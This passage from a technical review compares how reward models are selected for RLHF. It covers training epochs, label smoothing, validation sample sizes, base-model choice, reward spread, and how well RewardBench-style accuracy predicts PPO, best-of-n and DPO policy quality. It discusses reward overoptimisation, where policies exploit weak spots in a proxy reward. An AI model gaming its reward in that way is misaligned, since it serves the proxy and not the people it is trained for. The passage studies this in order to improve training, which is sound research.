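Two epochs gave the best score in four of the five settings, and three epochs never did. At the highest learning rate, each extra epoch made the model worse. Two of the team's models with the same listed settings scored 60.0 and 59.1, so gains of 0.3 or 1.1 points could easily come from the random seed. The gains of 2.9 and 3.5 points are more convincing.

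After this comparison, the team stopped testing three-epoch runs and kept testing one and two epochs. Eight of their 18 best models had trained for two epochs. These 18 were selected as the top scorers on RewardBench 2 for each combination of base model and training data, so the count is evidence that a second epoch is often worth trying, but it doesn't measure the average effect of adding one.

In one comparison, a second epoch also did no visible harm to the policy, though it brought no improvement either. Two of the reward models that the team used for PPO differed, in their listed settings, only in the number of epochs. The one trained for two epochs scored 68.7 on RewardBench 2 and the other scored 64.8, but the policies trained with them averaged 59.8 and 59.9, respectively, on nine tasks.

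### Smoothing the labels

Zhu and colleagues propose changing the labels during training so that further epochs do less damage. In their method, iterative data smoothing, each label moves part of the way towards the model's own prediction after every epoch:

new label = (1 − w) × old label + w × predicted probability.

In the experiments with language models, w was 0.7. Suppose the label for a pair is 1, meaning that response A won, and after the first epoch the model gives A a 60% chance of winning. The new label is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.72. The loss is now lowest when A's reward leads by about 0.94, whereas with a label of 1 it would keep falling as the lead grew. If the model had given A only a 20% chance, the label would drop to 0.44, and the next epoch would push A's chance up towards 44% instead of 100%.

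The effect depends on how often a comparison occurs. If the comparison is common, the two scores reach roughly the right values before the labels have moved much. If it is rare, the labels drift towards 0.5 first, and the scores stay close together.

To test the method, the team had a 6-billion-parameter reward model relabel pairs from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. This larger model served as the true reward. With smoothed labels, the loss fell and then levelled off. When the team trained a 125-million-parameter policy with PPO, the true reward began to fall within a few thousand steps under the ordinary reward model but kept rising under the one trained on smoothed labels.

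The experiment suits the method because the larger model sampled each label from its Bradley–Terry probabilities, which gave the labels random noise but none of the systematic errors that human raters make. If a reward model has already learned such an error, mixing its predictions into the labels could reinforce the error. Smoothing also still requires choosing a checkpoint. Zhu and colleagues restored the best one at the end of each epoch, because bad labels from one epoch can hurt the next. In their mathematical analysis, the scores stop changing only when both responses have the same score, so training would eventually erase what the model had learned.

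A simpler technique, label smoothing, treats every label as slightly uncertain from the start. Yang and colleagues tried it with 400,000 training pairs, and accuracy on held-out pairs fell from 72.1% to 71.5%.

### Choosing on 128 examples

Any stopping rule needs enough validation pairs to tell checkpoints apart. In *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets and kept the checkpoints with the highest accuracy on 128 held-out examples. An accuracy of 70% measured on 128 examples has a standard error of about 4 points and a 95% interval from 62% to 78%.

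Scoring every checkpoint on the same examples helps, but 128 pairs are still too few. Two checkpoints that differ on 10% of pairs would differ on only about 13 of them. If one checkpoint is truly 1 point better, it would score higher about 64% of the time, counting ties as half. With 2,000 pairs, that would rise to about 92%.

Wang and colleagues also used 128 examples to report the accuracy of their finished reward models, because the models were slow to run. On a dataset of summaries, which came with 86,100 validation examples, their new type of reward model scored 72.66% and the ordinary type 68.75%, or 93 correct answers against 88. If the 128 examples were the same ones the team used to choose the checkpoints, both figures are probably too high as well.

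The team used a larger sample to choose the loss function for the new type of reward model. On 500 held-out examples, one alternative was about 5 points less accurate. If the two versions gave different answers on 20% of the examples, the standard error of the accuracy gap is 2 points, so the result is fairly reliable. Neighbouring checkpoints usually differ by much less than 5 points, so choosing between them takes more data.

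### Learning rate and training data

The learning rate and the number of epochs partly substitute for each other, because both affect how far training moves the weights. In Malik and colleagues' comparison, two epochs at 1 × 10⁻⁶ scored almost the same as one epoch at 3 × 10⁻⁶, 60.1 against 60.0. The learning rate can also matter more than the length of training. Three learning rates gave scores from 55.6 to 60.0 after one epoch on the same data. A developer who fixes the learning rate and varies only the epochs may conclude that long training is harmful when the rate is actually too high.

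The best learning rate may also differ between base models, so Ahrabian and colleagues tried ten for each one, from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁶. With several checkpoints per run, such a search produces dozens of candidates for each base model, all compared on the same validation set.

Malik and colleagues found that combining their two training data mixtures beat using either one alone for every base model on which they tested all three options. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the larger mixture scored 69.4 on RewardBench 2, the smaller one 70.5 and both together 72.8. The averages don't show how much the mixtures differed by domain. Starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, the larger mixture scored 74.3 on factuality and 71.3 on Focus, while the smaller one scored 62.9 and 93.7. The better choice between them would depend on what people will ask the policy to do.

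Comparing data mixtures is harder than comparing checkpoints, because a validation set drawn from one mixture favours models trained on that mixture. Even when models share a training dataset, held-out pairs from that dataset can mislead. Yang and colleagues trained one model normally on 8,000 pairs and another with the base model's weights frozen, so that only the final scoring layers could learn. On held-out pairs from the same source, the normally trained model scored 66.1% and the frozen model 62.2%. On a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the frozen model led with 68.8% to the other's 65.1%, and on a third test they were level. With 40,000 training pairs, the normally trained model was ahead on all three. When data are scarce, a developer should include some validation pairs from a different source.

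In one experiment by Singhal and colleagues, selecting by validation accuracy would have rejected useful data. They removed pairs from a set of technical questions until longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often. Validation accuracy dropped from 70% to 61.9%, perhaps partly because longer answers were still preferred more often in the validation pairs. Yet AI judges preferred the resulting policy to the standard one 57% of the time, although its answers averaged 148 tokens against 257. The same treatment failed on a set of synthetic dialogues, where the judges preferred the new policy only 44% of the time.

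### The base model

Developers often take the base model as given. In December 2024, models from the Llama 3 family made up half of the top 30 entries on the first RewardBench. Ahrabian and colleagues tested this default by training reward models from 40 chat models (0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters) on the same data. They compared each model with the Llama 3 model in its size group. Across the three groups, the best alternatives scored 3% to 14% higher on RewardBench. These are relative gains, so 14% on a score of 70 would be about 10 points. The best alternatives came from the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, which newer models have since overtaken, but the size of the gap is a good reason to include the base model in the search.

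Trying every base model takes a lot of computing time. The team's experiments took about 4,500 GPU hours, so they looked for a way to predict the results from published information. Many ordinary benchmarks correlated with RewardBench scores at 0.8 or more, but even these identified the top few models poorly. A formula combining two coding tests, a toxicity test, an instruction-following test and the number of parameters did better. Its top five to ten picks overlapped with the true top five to ten by 18% more on average than those of the most correlated single benchmark. However, the team fitted the final formula to the same 40 models, so it would probably do worse on new ones. It suits drawing up a shortlist better than making the final choice.

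The training stage from which a developer takes the base model also matters. Ahrabian and colleagues got a RewardBench score of 72.9 from the raw Llama 3.1 8B model and 84.2 from the Tulu version after supervised fine-tuning. The score fell to 81.6 when they started from the model after DPO, and to 80.2 when they started from the final model, after reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues tested the same four starting points with far more training data and the newer RewardBench 2. They also found the raw model worst, at 64.9, but the three later stages scored almost the same, at 68.2, 68.7 and 68.7. Both results favour starting from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. The results differ on whether starting from a later stage lowers the score, perhaps because of the difference in training data.

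Ahrabian and colleagues measured only RewardBench accuracy and trained no policies. The base model with the highest accuracy can still be the wrong choice for a particular policy. Malik and colleagues saw much weaker PPO results when the reward model and the policy came from different lineages.

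## How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

Several teams have trained policies with different reward models and checked whether the more accurate reward models produced better policies. Accuracy reliably identifies bad reward models. It predicts the results of best-of-n fairly well and those of policy-gradient training less well. Among competent reward models, it sometimes doesn't predict policy quality at all.

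Most of these studies report either Spearman's or Pearson's correlation. Spearman's compares two rankings and is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. Pearson's uses the values themselves and is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line.

### If every error were random noise

In the simplest case, accuracy settles everything. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, with standard deviations s and t. Take two random responses to the same prompt and look at the difference in their true rewards and the difference in their proxy rewards. Both differences are normal with mean zero, and the correlation between them is

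ρ = s / √(s² + t²).

The reward model ranks the pair correctly when the two differences have the same sign. To find how often that happens, we divide each difference by its standard deviation and call the results X (true) and Y (proxy). Then Y = X cos θ + W sin θ, where cos θ = ρ and W is a standard normal variable independent of X.

Now plot X and W as the coordinates of a point. Since both are standard normal and independent, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. X changes sign along one line through the origin and Y along another, and the angle between the lines is θ. The signs differ only in the two wedges between the lines, which take up 2θ of the full circle's 2π. The accuracy A is therefore 1 − θ/π, which gives

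ρ = cos(π(1 − A)) = sin(π(A − ½)).

With normal variables, responses whose proxy reward is one point above average have a true reward that is ρ² points above average. The share of the proxy gain that is real is therefore

ρ² = sin²(π(A − ½)).

Wen and colleagues analysed the same model but solved it numerically. The formula gives these values:

| Accuracy | Share of the proxy gain that is real (ρ²) | True gain compared with a perfect reward model (ρ) |
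|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 70% | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The last column matters more for choosing a candidate. It is higher than the middle one because noise spreads out the scores, which inflates the proxy gain. The best of 16 draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so if true rewards have a standard deviation of 1, selecting with a perfect reward model raises the true reward by 1.77. The scores of a model with 75% accuracy have a standard deviation of 1.41, so its proxy reward rises by 2.50. The true reward rises by half as much, 1.25, which is 71% of the perfect model's gain. Going from 70% to 80% accuracy would increase the true gain by 38%.

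The A in this formula is accuracy against the true reward on random pairs of the policy's own responses. A benchmark score can differ greatly from this. If a quarter of the labels are wrong at random, a measured accuracy of 70% corresponds to a true accuracy of 90%, and the real share is 0.90 instead of the 0.35 that the formula gives for 70%. Independent noise only shrinks gains, so if quality falls in an experiment, the reward model must be making some other kind of error.

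### Ten reward models that take turns as the target

Wen and colleagues ran an experiment close to this ideal case. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct on the same preference data, with a different share of the labels flipped for each. They then treated each of the ten in turn as the gold model and measured the accuracy of the other nine against it, which gave 90 pairs of a gold model and a proxy.

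They also optimised a policy with each reward model, using best-of-n with n = 1,280 and PPO without a KL penalty. They then measured the share of the gold model's own gain that the proxy achieved. This share had a Spearman correlation with accuracy of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, but reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different outcomes. The 90 pairs come from only ten reward models, so they are less informative than 90 independent pairs would be.

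Someone selecting a reward model cares most about the top of the ranking. For each gold model, the team took one divided by the rank of the most accurate proxy's policy among the nine, so the best policy scores 1 and the second best 0.5. The average was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, compared with 0.31 for a proxy picked at random. Choosing by accuracy clearly beat chance but often missed the best policy.

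A KL penalty had mixed effects. With β at 0.05, the Spearman correlation for PPO was 0.67, but the average for the most accurate proxy fell to 0.40. The correlation without a penalty was 0.48 in this comparison and 0.61 in the main experiment, so differences of 0.1 between settings may mean little.

The noise model failed in some of these cases. When Wen and colleagues plotted accuracy against the share of the proxy gain that was real, several reward models lay far from the predicted curve. The best-of-n results also depended on which model served as gold. When the gold model was trained on unflipped labels, the gold reward hardly dropped as n grew, which fits the noise model. When 15% of the gold model's training labels were flipped, the gold reward declined noticeably for nearly every proxy, which independent noise cannot cause. Some of these proxies were about as accurate as proxies in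 the first case.

Flipped labels are also a mild kind of error. Real candidates differ in their data and base models, so the team ran two further tests with best-of-n. One used reward models built from Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The other used reward models with the same base model but different amounts of training data, from a tenth of the dataset to all of it. The correlation was much lower in the second test, perhaps because the accuracies were so close together. A developer comparing checkpoints from one run is usually also choosing among models with similar accuracies.

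### Test pairs that predict better

The choice of test pairs also affects how well accuracy predicts the outcome. When Wen and colleagues used five responses per prompt instead of two, the Spearman correlation between accuracy and outcome rose from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. These gains are small, and they come partly from having more comparisons. A thousand responses make 500 comparisons with two per prompt and 2,000 with five. Calibration error hardly predicted the outcome, with correlations of 0.17 for best-of-n and 0.06 for PPO.

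More comparisons cost more if people make them, so the team also simulated noisy raters with a fixed number of pairwise judgements. Extra responses per prompt still helped for best-of-n, although each added response soon helped less when the number of judgements was small. They made no significant difference for PPO. Developers who can rank responses with a program or a trusted judge have more to gain from this approach than those who pay for every comparison.

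Taking the test responses from the policy itself did not consistently make accuracy a better predictor. The quality of the responses, as scored by the gold model, mattered more. Accuracy best predicted the outcome of best-of-n when the preferred response was middling and the rejected one was poor, and that of PPO when the preferred response was among the best and the rejected one was middling. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further than best-of-n does, so the reward model has to rank good responses correctly.

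The test prompts should resemble those the policy will receive. For best-of-n, accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated at 0.61 with the outcome on mathematics prompts, while accuracy on coding prompts correlated at only 0.24 with the same outcome. This pattern disappeared with PPO, where accuracy on mathematics correlated at just 0.15 with the mathematics outcome. PPO trains on all kinds of prompts at once, and what the policy learns from one kind can affect how it responds to the others. The correlation for PPO also fell steadily as the share of reworded test prompts rose.

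Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, compared 16 ways of building a test set for mathematics, where a checkable answer can stand in for the true reward. They used 14 public reward models, some of which score each step of a solution separately. For every reward model, they ran best-of-n with up to 1,024 responses per problem and plotted two curves against the distance from the starting policy, one for the proxy reward and one for the true reward. They defined the degree of overoptimisation as

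γ = (area between the two curves) / (area under the true-reward curve).

If the proxy curve always lies above the true curve, and the areas under them are 10 and 8, γ is 0.25. Measuring γ takes more than 500,000 generated responses per reward model, so the team looked for a test that took less compute to predict it. The table shows five of the 16 designs. For each, it gives r², the square of Pearson's correlation between the test score and γ, for two policies.

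| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | To pass, the reward model must score | r², MetaMath Mistral 7B | r², Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One written by a person | One from GPT-4 before alignment training | The correct one higher | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One from a randomly chosen model | The correct one higher | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One rewritten by GPT-4o | One answer in three styles | The correct one above all three | 0.21 | 0.07 |
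| One rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine from various models | The correct one above all nine | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Three from various models | Three from various models | Every correct one above every incorrect one | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The first design comes from the mathematics part of the original RewardBench, and its scores barely predict overoptimisation. The human solutions average 219 tokens, while the machine-written ones average 407. The human solutions also often skip steps, so a reward model can distinguish the two by style as well as format. Using answers from several models helped much more than restyling a single answer, which suggests that a private validation set should also draw on several models.

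A test that predicts γ well may predict PPO results less well. One design had an r² of about 0.9 for γ but only 0.74 for PPO results, while another design exceeded 0.83 for PPO results. The team compares this to Goodhart's law and warns against designing a test purely to match γ. The evidence is thin, though, because the two PPO values correspond to correlations of 0.86 and 0.91, which are hard to tell apart with 14 reward models.

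Kim and colleagues also compared two ways of scoring the same responses. Requiring every correct answer to beat every incorrect one gave better predictions for best-of-n, while averaging over all pairs worked better for PPO. This makes sense because best-of-n only uses the top-scoring response, whereas PPO learns from the scores of all the responses it samples.

The team then tried the three-against-three design on code and safety with nine reward models and best-of-16. It predicted results on code better than RewardBench and RM-Bench, another public test, did. On safety, its Spearman correlation was above 0.6, while RM-Bench scores had a strong negative correlation with the outcome. However, GPT-4o-mini judged the safety results, and r² was not statistically significant for safety.

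### A plateau in PPO training

RewardBench 2 shows most clearly how best-of-n and training differ. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-16 on seven benchmarks, including mathematics, coding and general knowledge. The Pearson correlation between RewardBench 2 score and average benchmark result was 0.87. Scores in the factuality domain predicted the overall average best, and mathematics scores predicted both mathematics and coding results well.

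This figure is partly due to the choice of policy. The responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which had supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. With stronger chat models, so many of the 16 responses were correct that the choice of reward model made less difference. The reward model's accuracy will therefore probably matter less when a developer applies best-of-n to a strong policy on easy tasks.

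The team then trained the same policy by PPO with 17 of the reward models. The average over nine tasks was 54.1 before training.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 average | PPO average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, same lineage and prompts as the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Poor, same lineage and prompts | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
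| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Same lineage, but trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

Among reasonably good reward models, better ones brought no visible benefit in PPO. For the nine models in the first row, the Pearson correlation between the published RewardBench 2 and PPO scores is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Adding the three poor models raises it to 0.88. Either figure alone would be misleading, since a developer has usually discarded the broken candidates before facing the difficult choice.

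The nine reward models may have differed in quality despite the plateau, because noise could have hidden real differences. Two of them had the same listed training settings, yet their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3, a gap two-thirds as large as the full range of 59.5 to 60.7. The team also reported each policy's best intermediate checkpoint across several settings, so a reward model whose policy deteriorated late in training would look as good as one whose policy kept improving.

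*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports question-answering experiments in which moderately accurate reward models trained better policies than the most accurate ones. The same pattern may be present in the results of Malik and colleagues, where the best PPO result came from a reward model that scored only 55.5 on RewardBench 2. However, that result was only 0.6 points above the average of the nine, so chance could explain it. One possible cause of such reversals is reward spread, which accuracy doesn't measure.

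### A mismatch in lineage or prompts

The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored highest of the 17 on RewardBench 2 and also gave the best results in best-of-16 sampling. In PPO, they improved the policy by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, while the nine competent models from the policy's own lineage improved it by 5.4 to 6.6 points.

One comparison isolates the effect of the base model fairly well. It used reward models trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from Tulu 3 8B SFT with the same preference data, learning rate and number of epochs. The Llama-based model scored 69.5 on RewardBench 2, and the policy trained with it scored 56.4. The two Tulu-based models scored about 60 and 59 on RewardBench 2, and their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3. Choosing the reward model by accuracy would therefore have lowered the policy's score by 3 to 4 points. Both base models descend from the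 same pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, but that was not enough to make accuracy a reliable guide to the better policy.

A mismatch in prompts hurt PPO results less. PPO used prompts from the larger of the team's two data mixtures. With a Tulu-based reward model trained only on the smaller mixture, PPO scored 58.5. With one trained on both mixtures and otherwise the same settings, it scored 60.4. These two reward models scored 65.8 and 68.0 on RewardBench 2. Models trained only on the larger mixture scored lower than both on that benchmark but did better in PPO, so the reward model's familiarity with the prompts seems to matter more than a few points of accuracy.

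Malik and colleagues repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained. They found the same pattern with RM-Bench, PPE and the original RewardBench, so it is not specific to their own test. Still, the lineage result is based on only three reward models and one policy, and they did not establish why it occurs. For practical reasons, they also left out reward models with a different tokenizer (the component that splits text into units), so it is unclear how the result would extend to those.

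They advise copying the recipe of the top model on a leaderboard instead of using the model itself. A developer would train a reward model from the policy's own lineage, with the leader's data and settings, and include prompts like those in the reinforcement learning run. Using the leading public model directly is reasonable for best-of-n, where the mismatch did no visible harm.

### Votes from people

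Frick and colleagues are the only team here that had people compare the trained policies. They chose nine popular reward models with high scores on RewardBench and sampled 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for each of 8,000 prompts. They used each reward model's scores to build a separate training set, with the top-scoring response to each prompt as the preferred one and a response from a random position in the model's ranking as the rejected one. They used the same random positions for all nine models. Running DPO on each set produced nine policies.

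The team put the policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024 and collected 12,190 votes, about 190 for each pair of models. The policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, and the starting model was rated 1178. A gap of that size between the best and worst policies means the best would win about 56% of direct comparisons. Four policies clearly beat the starting model, and four scored slightly below it, though within the margin of error. The reward model's size predicted the policy's rating poorly. The reward model with 340 billion parameters trained the lowest-rated policy, and the policy trained with InternLM2's 7-billion model was rated 1204, compared with 1173 for the one trained with its 20-billion model.

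Accuracy on individual votes predicted these ratings best. The team reports a Pearson correlation of 0.77 for its evaluations overall, which rose to 0.80 when it judged each reward model by its weakest categories of prompt instead of its average. The team suggests that a policy can exploit any domain where the reward model is weak, so it is worth checking the lowest domain score as well as the mean. Accuracy on questions with verifiable answers predicted the ratings less well, and mathematics was the most useful single domain.

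Some plausible measures did not predict the quality of the trained policy. Agreement between a reward model's ranking of the 20 chatbots and the ranking from human votes had almost no correlation with it. A reward model can learn which chatbots are generally better without learning which of two answers from the same chatbot is better, and training depends on the second ability. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the policies' ratings. All nine reward models had been chosen from the top of that leaderboard, so the result suggests that differences at the top had stopped being informative, perhaps because developers had tuned their models to the test. It doesn't show that a low score is a good sign.

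Nine outcomes are very few for comparing so many measures. PPE has 12 metrics and 12 domains, and the best of 20 unrelated measures would typically reach a correlation of about 0.6 with nine outcomes by chance. A correlation of 0.77 from nine models has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95, even before accounting for the selection of the best measure from many. In the published figures, average accuracy on verifiable questions has a correlation of 0.60 with the ratings, but this drops to 0.33 without the top-rated model, Athene-RM-70B.

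The test's setup also made it easier for accuracy to predict the policies' ratings. The votes used to measure accuracy and the votes used to rate the policies came from the same website, so a reward model that matched its users' tastes would do well on both. When the team adjusted the ratings for style, the correlations with accuracy on votes fell slightly, while those with verifiable correctness did not change. All the training responses also came from the starting model, so the policy could not find new kinds of responses that the reward models overrate, as it could in PPO.

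### Personal preferences

Predicting the outcome is even harder when the target is one person's preferences. Two recent studies came to different conclusions about whether better tests can help.

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* that research on personalised models has concentrated on reward model accuracy, assuming that better ranking leads to better personalised behaviour. They conclude that the measures the field optimises fail to predict performance in deployment.

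Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Personalized RewardBench* that a better test narrows the gap. Their test has 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of points that matter to that user. For each question, a language model wrote one answer that covers these points and one that avoids them. Gemini 3 Flash, the best reward model they tested, got 72% to 76% of the pairs right, depending on the subject.

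The comparison with trained policies used six reward models and a small policy, Qwen 2.5 0.5B Instruct. A larger language model judged the policy's answers against each user's list. The Spearman correlation between reward model accuracy and the judge's scores was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. The correlations were lower for two earlier tests of personal preferences, at 0.09 for both tests with best-of-16 and at 0.03 and 0.14 with PPO.

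The data do not support Ma and colleagues' description of their correlation as strong. With six reward models, a Spearman correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and swapping two neighbours in one ranking can move it from 0.09 to 0.26. The paper gives narrow confidence intervals for each reward model's accuracy, based on about a thousand pairs per subject, but these do not show how well accuracy would predict the outcome for other reward models. Its results are compatible with Rezk and colleagues' pessimistic verdict.

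The test also may not isolate personal taste well. In the main comparison, the reward models received only the question and the answer, with no information about the user. They could still beat chance because the answers also differed in general quality. Human raters scored the preferred answers 4.9 to 5.0 out of 5 for helpfulness and the rejected ones 4.3 to 4.6.

### Why the results differ

The studies varied the candidates, the optimiser and the judge all at once, so their correlations are not directly comparable.

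| Study | Candidates | Optimiser | Judge of the policy | Correlation with outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 with flipped labels | Best-of-1,280; PPO | Another of the ten | 0.75; 0.61 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113; 17 | Best-of-16; PPO | Benchmark tasks | 0.87; plateau |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 leading public models | DPO | Votes from people | 0.77 |
| Kim and colleagues | 14 public models | PPO | Correct answers in mathematics | About 0.9 with the best test |
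| Ma and colleagues | 6 public models | Best-of-16; PPO | Language model with a list of points | 0.26; 0.37 |

The correlation between accuracy and outcome depends heavily on how much the candidates vary in accuracy. Suppose the correlation is 0.87 in a broad collection of reward models, the relationship is linear, and the scatter around the line is the same everywhere. The correlation falls to about 0.5 in a subset where accuracy varies a third as much, and to about 0.33 where it varies a fifth as much. Each additional point of accuracy still predicts the same change in outcome, but the candidates differ by fewer points while the scatter stays the same. The checkpoints of a single run usually span a much narrower range of accuracy than the 113 models behind the 0.87.

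Best-of-n chooses among responses that the starting policy would write anyway, so the reward model only has to rank them. PPO changes the policy, which then writes responses that no test set contained, and the size of the score differences matters as well as their order. Training also adds noise through random seeds and settings. This may be why accuracy usually predicted best-of-n results better than PPO results. The study by Ma and colleagues is an exception, but with six reward models the difference between 0.26 and 0.37 is negligible.

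Correlations also tend to be higher when the test and the final judgement use the same standard. A test built from Chatbot Arena votes predicted Chatbot Arena ratings, and a test of mathematical correctness predicted mathematical correctness. Wen and colleagues matched the standards most closely, using one reward model both to label the test pairs and to judge the policy. They also tried a looser match, comparing public reward models' RewardBench scores with their best-of-32 results on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, as graded by GPT-4o. The relationship was still positive, but reward models with similar accuracy again produced noticeably different results.

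## Why equally accurate candidates teach differently

Accuracy doesn't measure the gaps between a reward model's scores, but policy-gradient training depends on them. Training also uses only the scores of responses that the current policy generates. Two equally accurate candidates can therefore change a policy at different speeds or in different directions, and the same candidate can improve one policy and damage another. Shang and colleagues trained four policies with each of 13 reward models. One of them, a small InternLM2 model, ranked 82.8% of test pairs correctly. It gave one policy the largest improvement of any reward model but gave the other three their worst results, and two of those ended up worse than they started.

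### Reward spread

Reward spread is how much a reward model's scores vary among the policy's own responses to the same prompt. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures it as the variance of those scores, averaged over prompts. For each prompt, the variance equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly drawn responses.

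To see why it matters, take a very simple policy that stores one adjustable number, a logit, for each response. A higher logit means a higher probability. One step of policy-gradient training changes a response's logit by

learning rate × probability of the response × (its score − the average score).

Suppose the policy writes four responses with equal probability. Candidate A scores them 1.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.0, while candidate B scores them 0.63, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.57. Both rank the responses identically, so they are equally accurate and best-of-n picks the same response with either. But A's scores have a variance of 0.2, while B's have a variance of 0.0005. With a learning rate of 1, one step with A raises the probability of the best response from 25% to 28.9%, while one step with B raises it to 25.2%. B needs about 20 steps to reach 28.9%.

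Razin and colleagues prove that low spread also slows training in realistic language models, which write one token at a time. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to raising either the true reward or the proxy reward, however accurate the reward model is. For the simple policy above, the minimum grows faster, in inverse proportion to the standard deviation.

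An inaccurate reward model, by contrast, can train a policy quickly, for example if it scores one excellent response far above the rest but ranks the rest in the wrong order. Razin and colleagues conclude that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train quickly and others slowly, not that accuracy is harmful. Their proofs assume exact gradients and very small steps, and don't apply to best-of-n, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

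### The Pythia experiments

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on a 2.8-billion-parameter policy from the open Pythia family. They trained it with RLOO on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. ArmoRM, a public reward model, served as the gold model and labelled all the pairs.

The experiment used six reward models. Five were trained on different mixtures of on-policy pairs, which came from the policy itself, and off-policy pairs, which came from other models' responses in UltraFeedback. The sixth was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This kept the ranking of responses to each prompt but nearly removed the score differences on that half.

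| Reward model | Spread | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, compressed on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed model raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on a proxy worked better than training on ArmoRM directly. With longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could start to fall. Accurate reward models also moved the policy less far, in KL divergence, for the same gold reward.

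After one epoch, spread had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold reward across the six reward models. The correlation was −0.28 for on-policy accuracy and −0.51 for off-policy accuracy. An average of spread and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

The artificial sixth model accounts for much of the contrast between spread and accuracy. The five trained models rank in the same order by spread, on-policy accuracy and gain in proxy reward, so without the sixth model, on-policy accuracy would have predicted the order of the gains as well as spread did. A wider spread also makes the same change in the policy produce a larger gain in proxy reward, so some of the relationship between spread and gains is arithmetic.

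Spread predicted the gold reward less well when the team repeated the experiment with a 1-billion-parameter policy. In three versions, which varied the policy's earlier training and the gold model, spread's correlations with the gold reward were 0.41, 0.26 and 0.39. The average of spread and accuracy had correlations of 0.89, 0.29 and 0.73. The evidence supports using spread alongside accuracy, but not choosing the candidate with the widest spread regardless of accuracy.

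The table also gives a reason to measure accuracy on the policy's own responses. The reward model trained only on off-policy pairs had the highest off-policy accuracy of the five, but the lowest on-policy accuracy and half the spread of the best. Razin and colleagues found that such models trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation. Wen and colleagues had found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's responses, perhaps because their reward models differed mainly in how many labels were flipped, not in where the training responses came from.

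A second set of experiments used four public reward models and several policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the widest spread for every policy and produced the largest gains in proxy reward, but it was the least accurate on the policies' responses and never gave the largest gain in gold reward. The best reward model depended on the policy. For a Llama 3.2 1B policy with only supervised fine-tuning, a Tulu 2 reward model gave the largest gain, 0.320 against 0.280 for the runner-up. For the instruction-tuned version of the same model, the Tulu reward model did worst of the four.

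### What normalisation changes

Multiplying all of B's scores by 20 would give B the same spread as A. Razin and colleagues therefore put every reward model on the same scale before comparing spreads. They sampled ten responses to each of 500 prompts, then divided each model's scores by their standard deviation across all 5,000 responses.

The total variance is then 1, so the spread is roughly the share that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. The rest comes from some prompts receiving higher scores than others, which doesn't help the policy choose between responses. These differences between prompts account for nearly 70% of the variance in the reward model with a spread of 0.314. Multiplying every score by the same number cannot change that share or fix a model whose scores are compressed on only some prompts. Razin and colleagues also warn that enlarging the scores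 amplifies the noise in gradients estimated from samples. In preliminary tests, rescaling did not change their results.

A uniformly compressed candidate like B may do better in practice than the theory suggests. Most training runs, including the paper's, use the Adam optimiser, which adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradients and so would remove much of B's disadvantage. A KL penalty would still hold the policy back more with B, because B's scores are so small.

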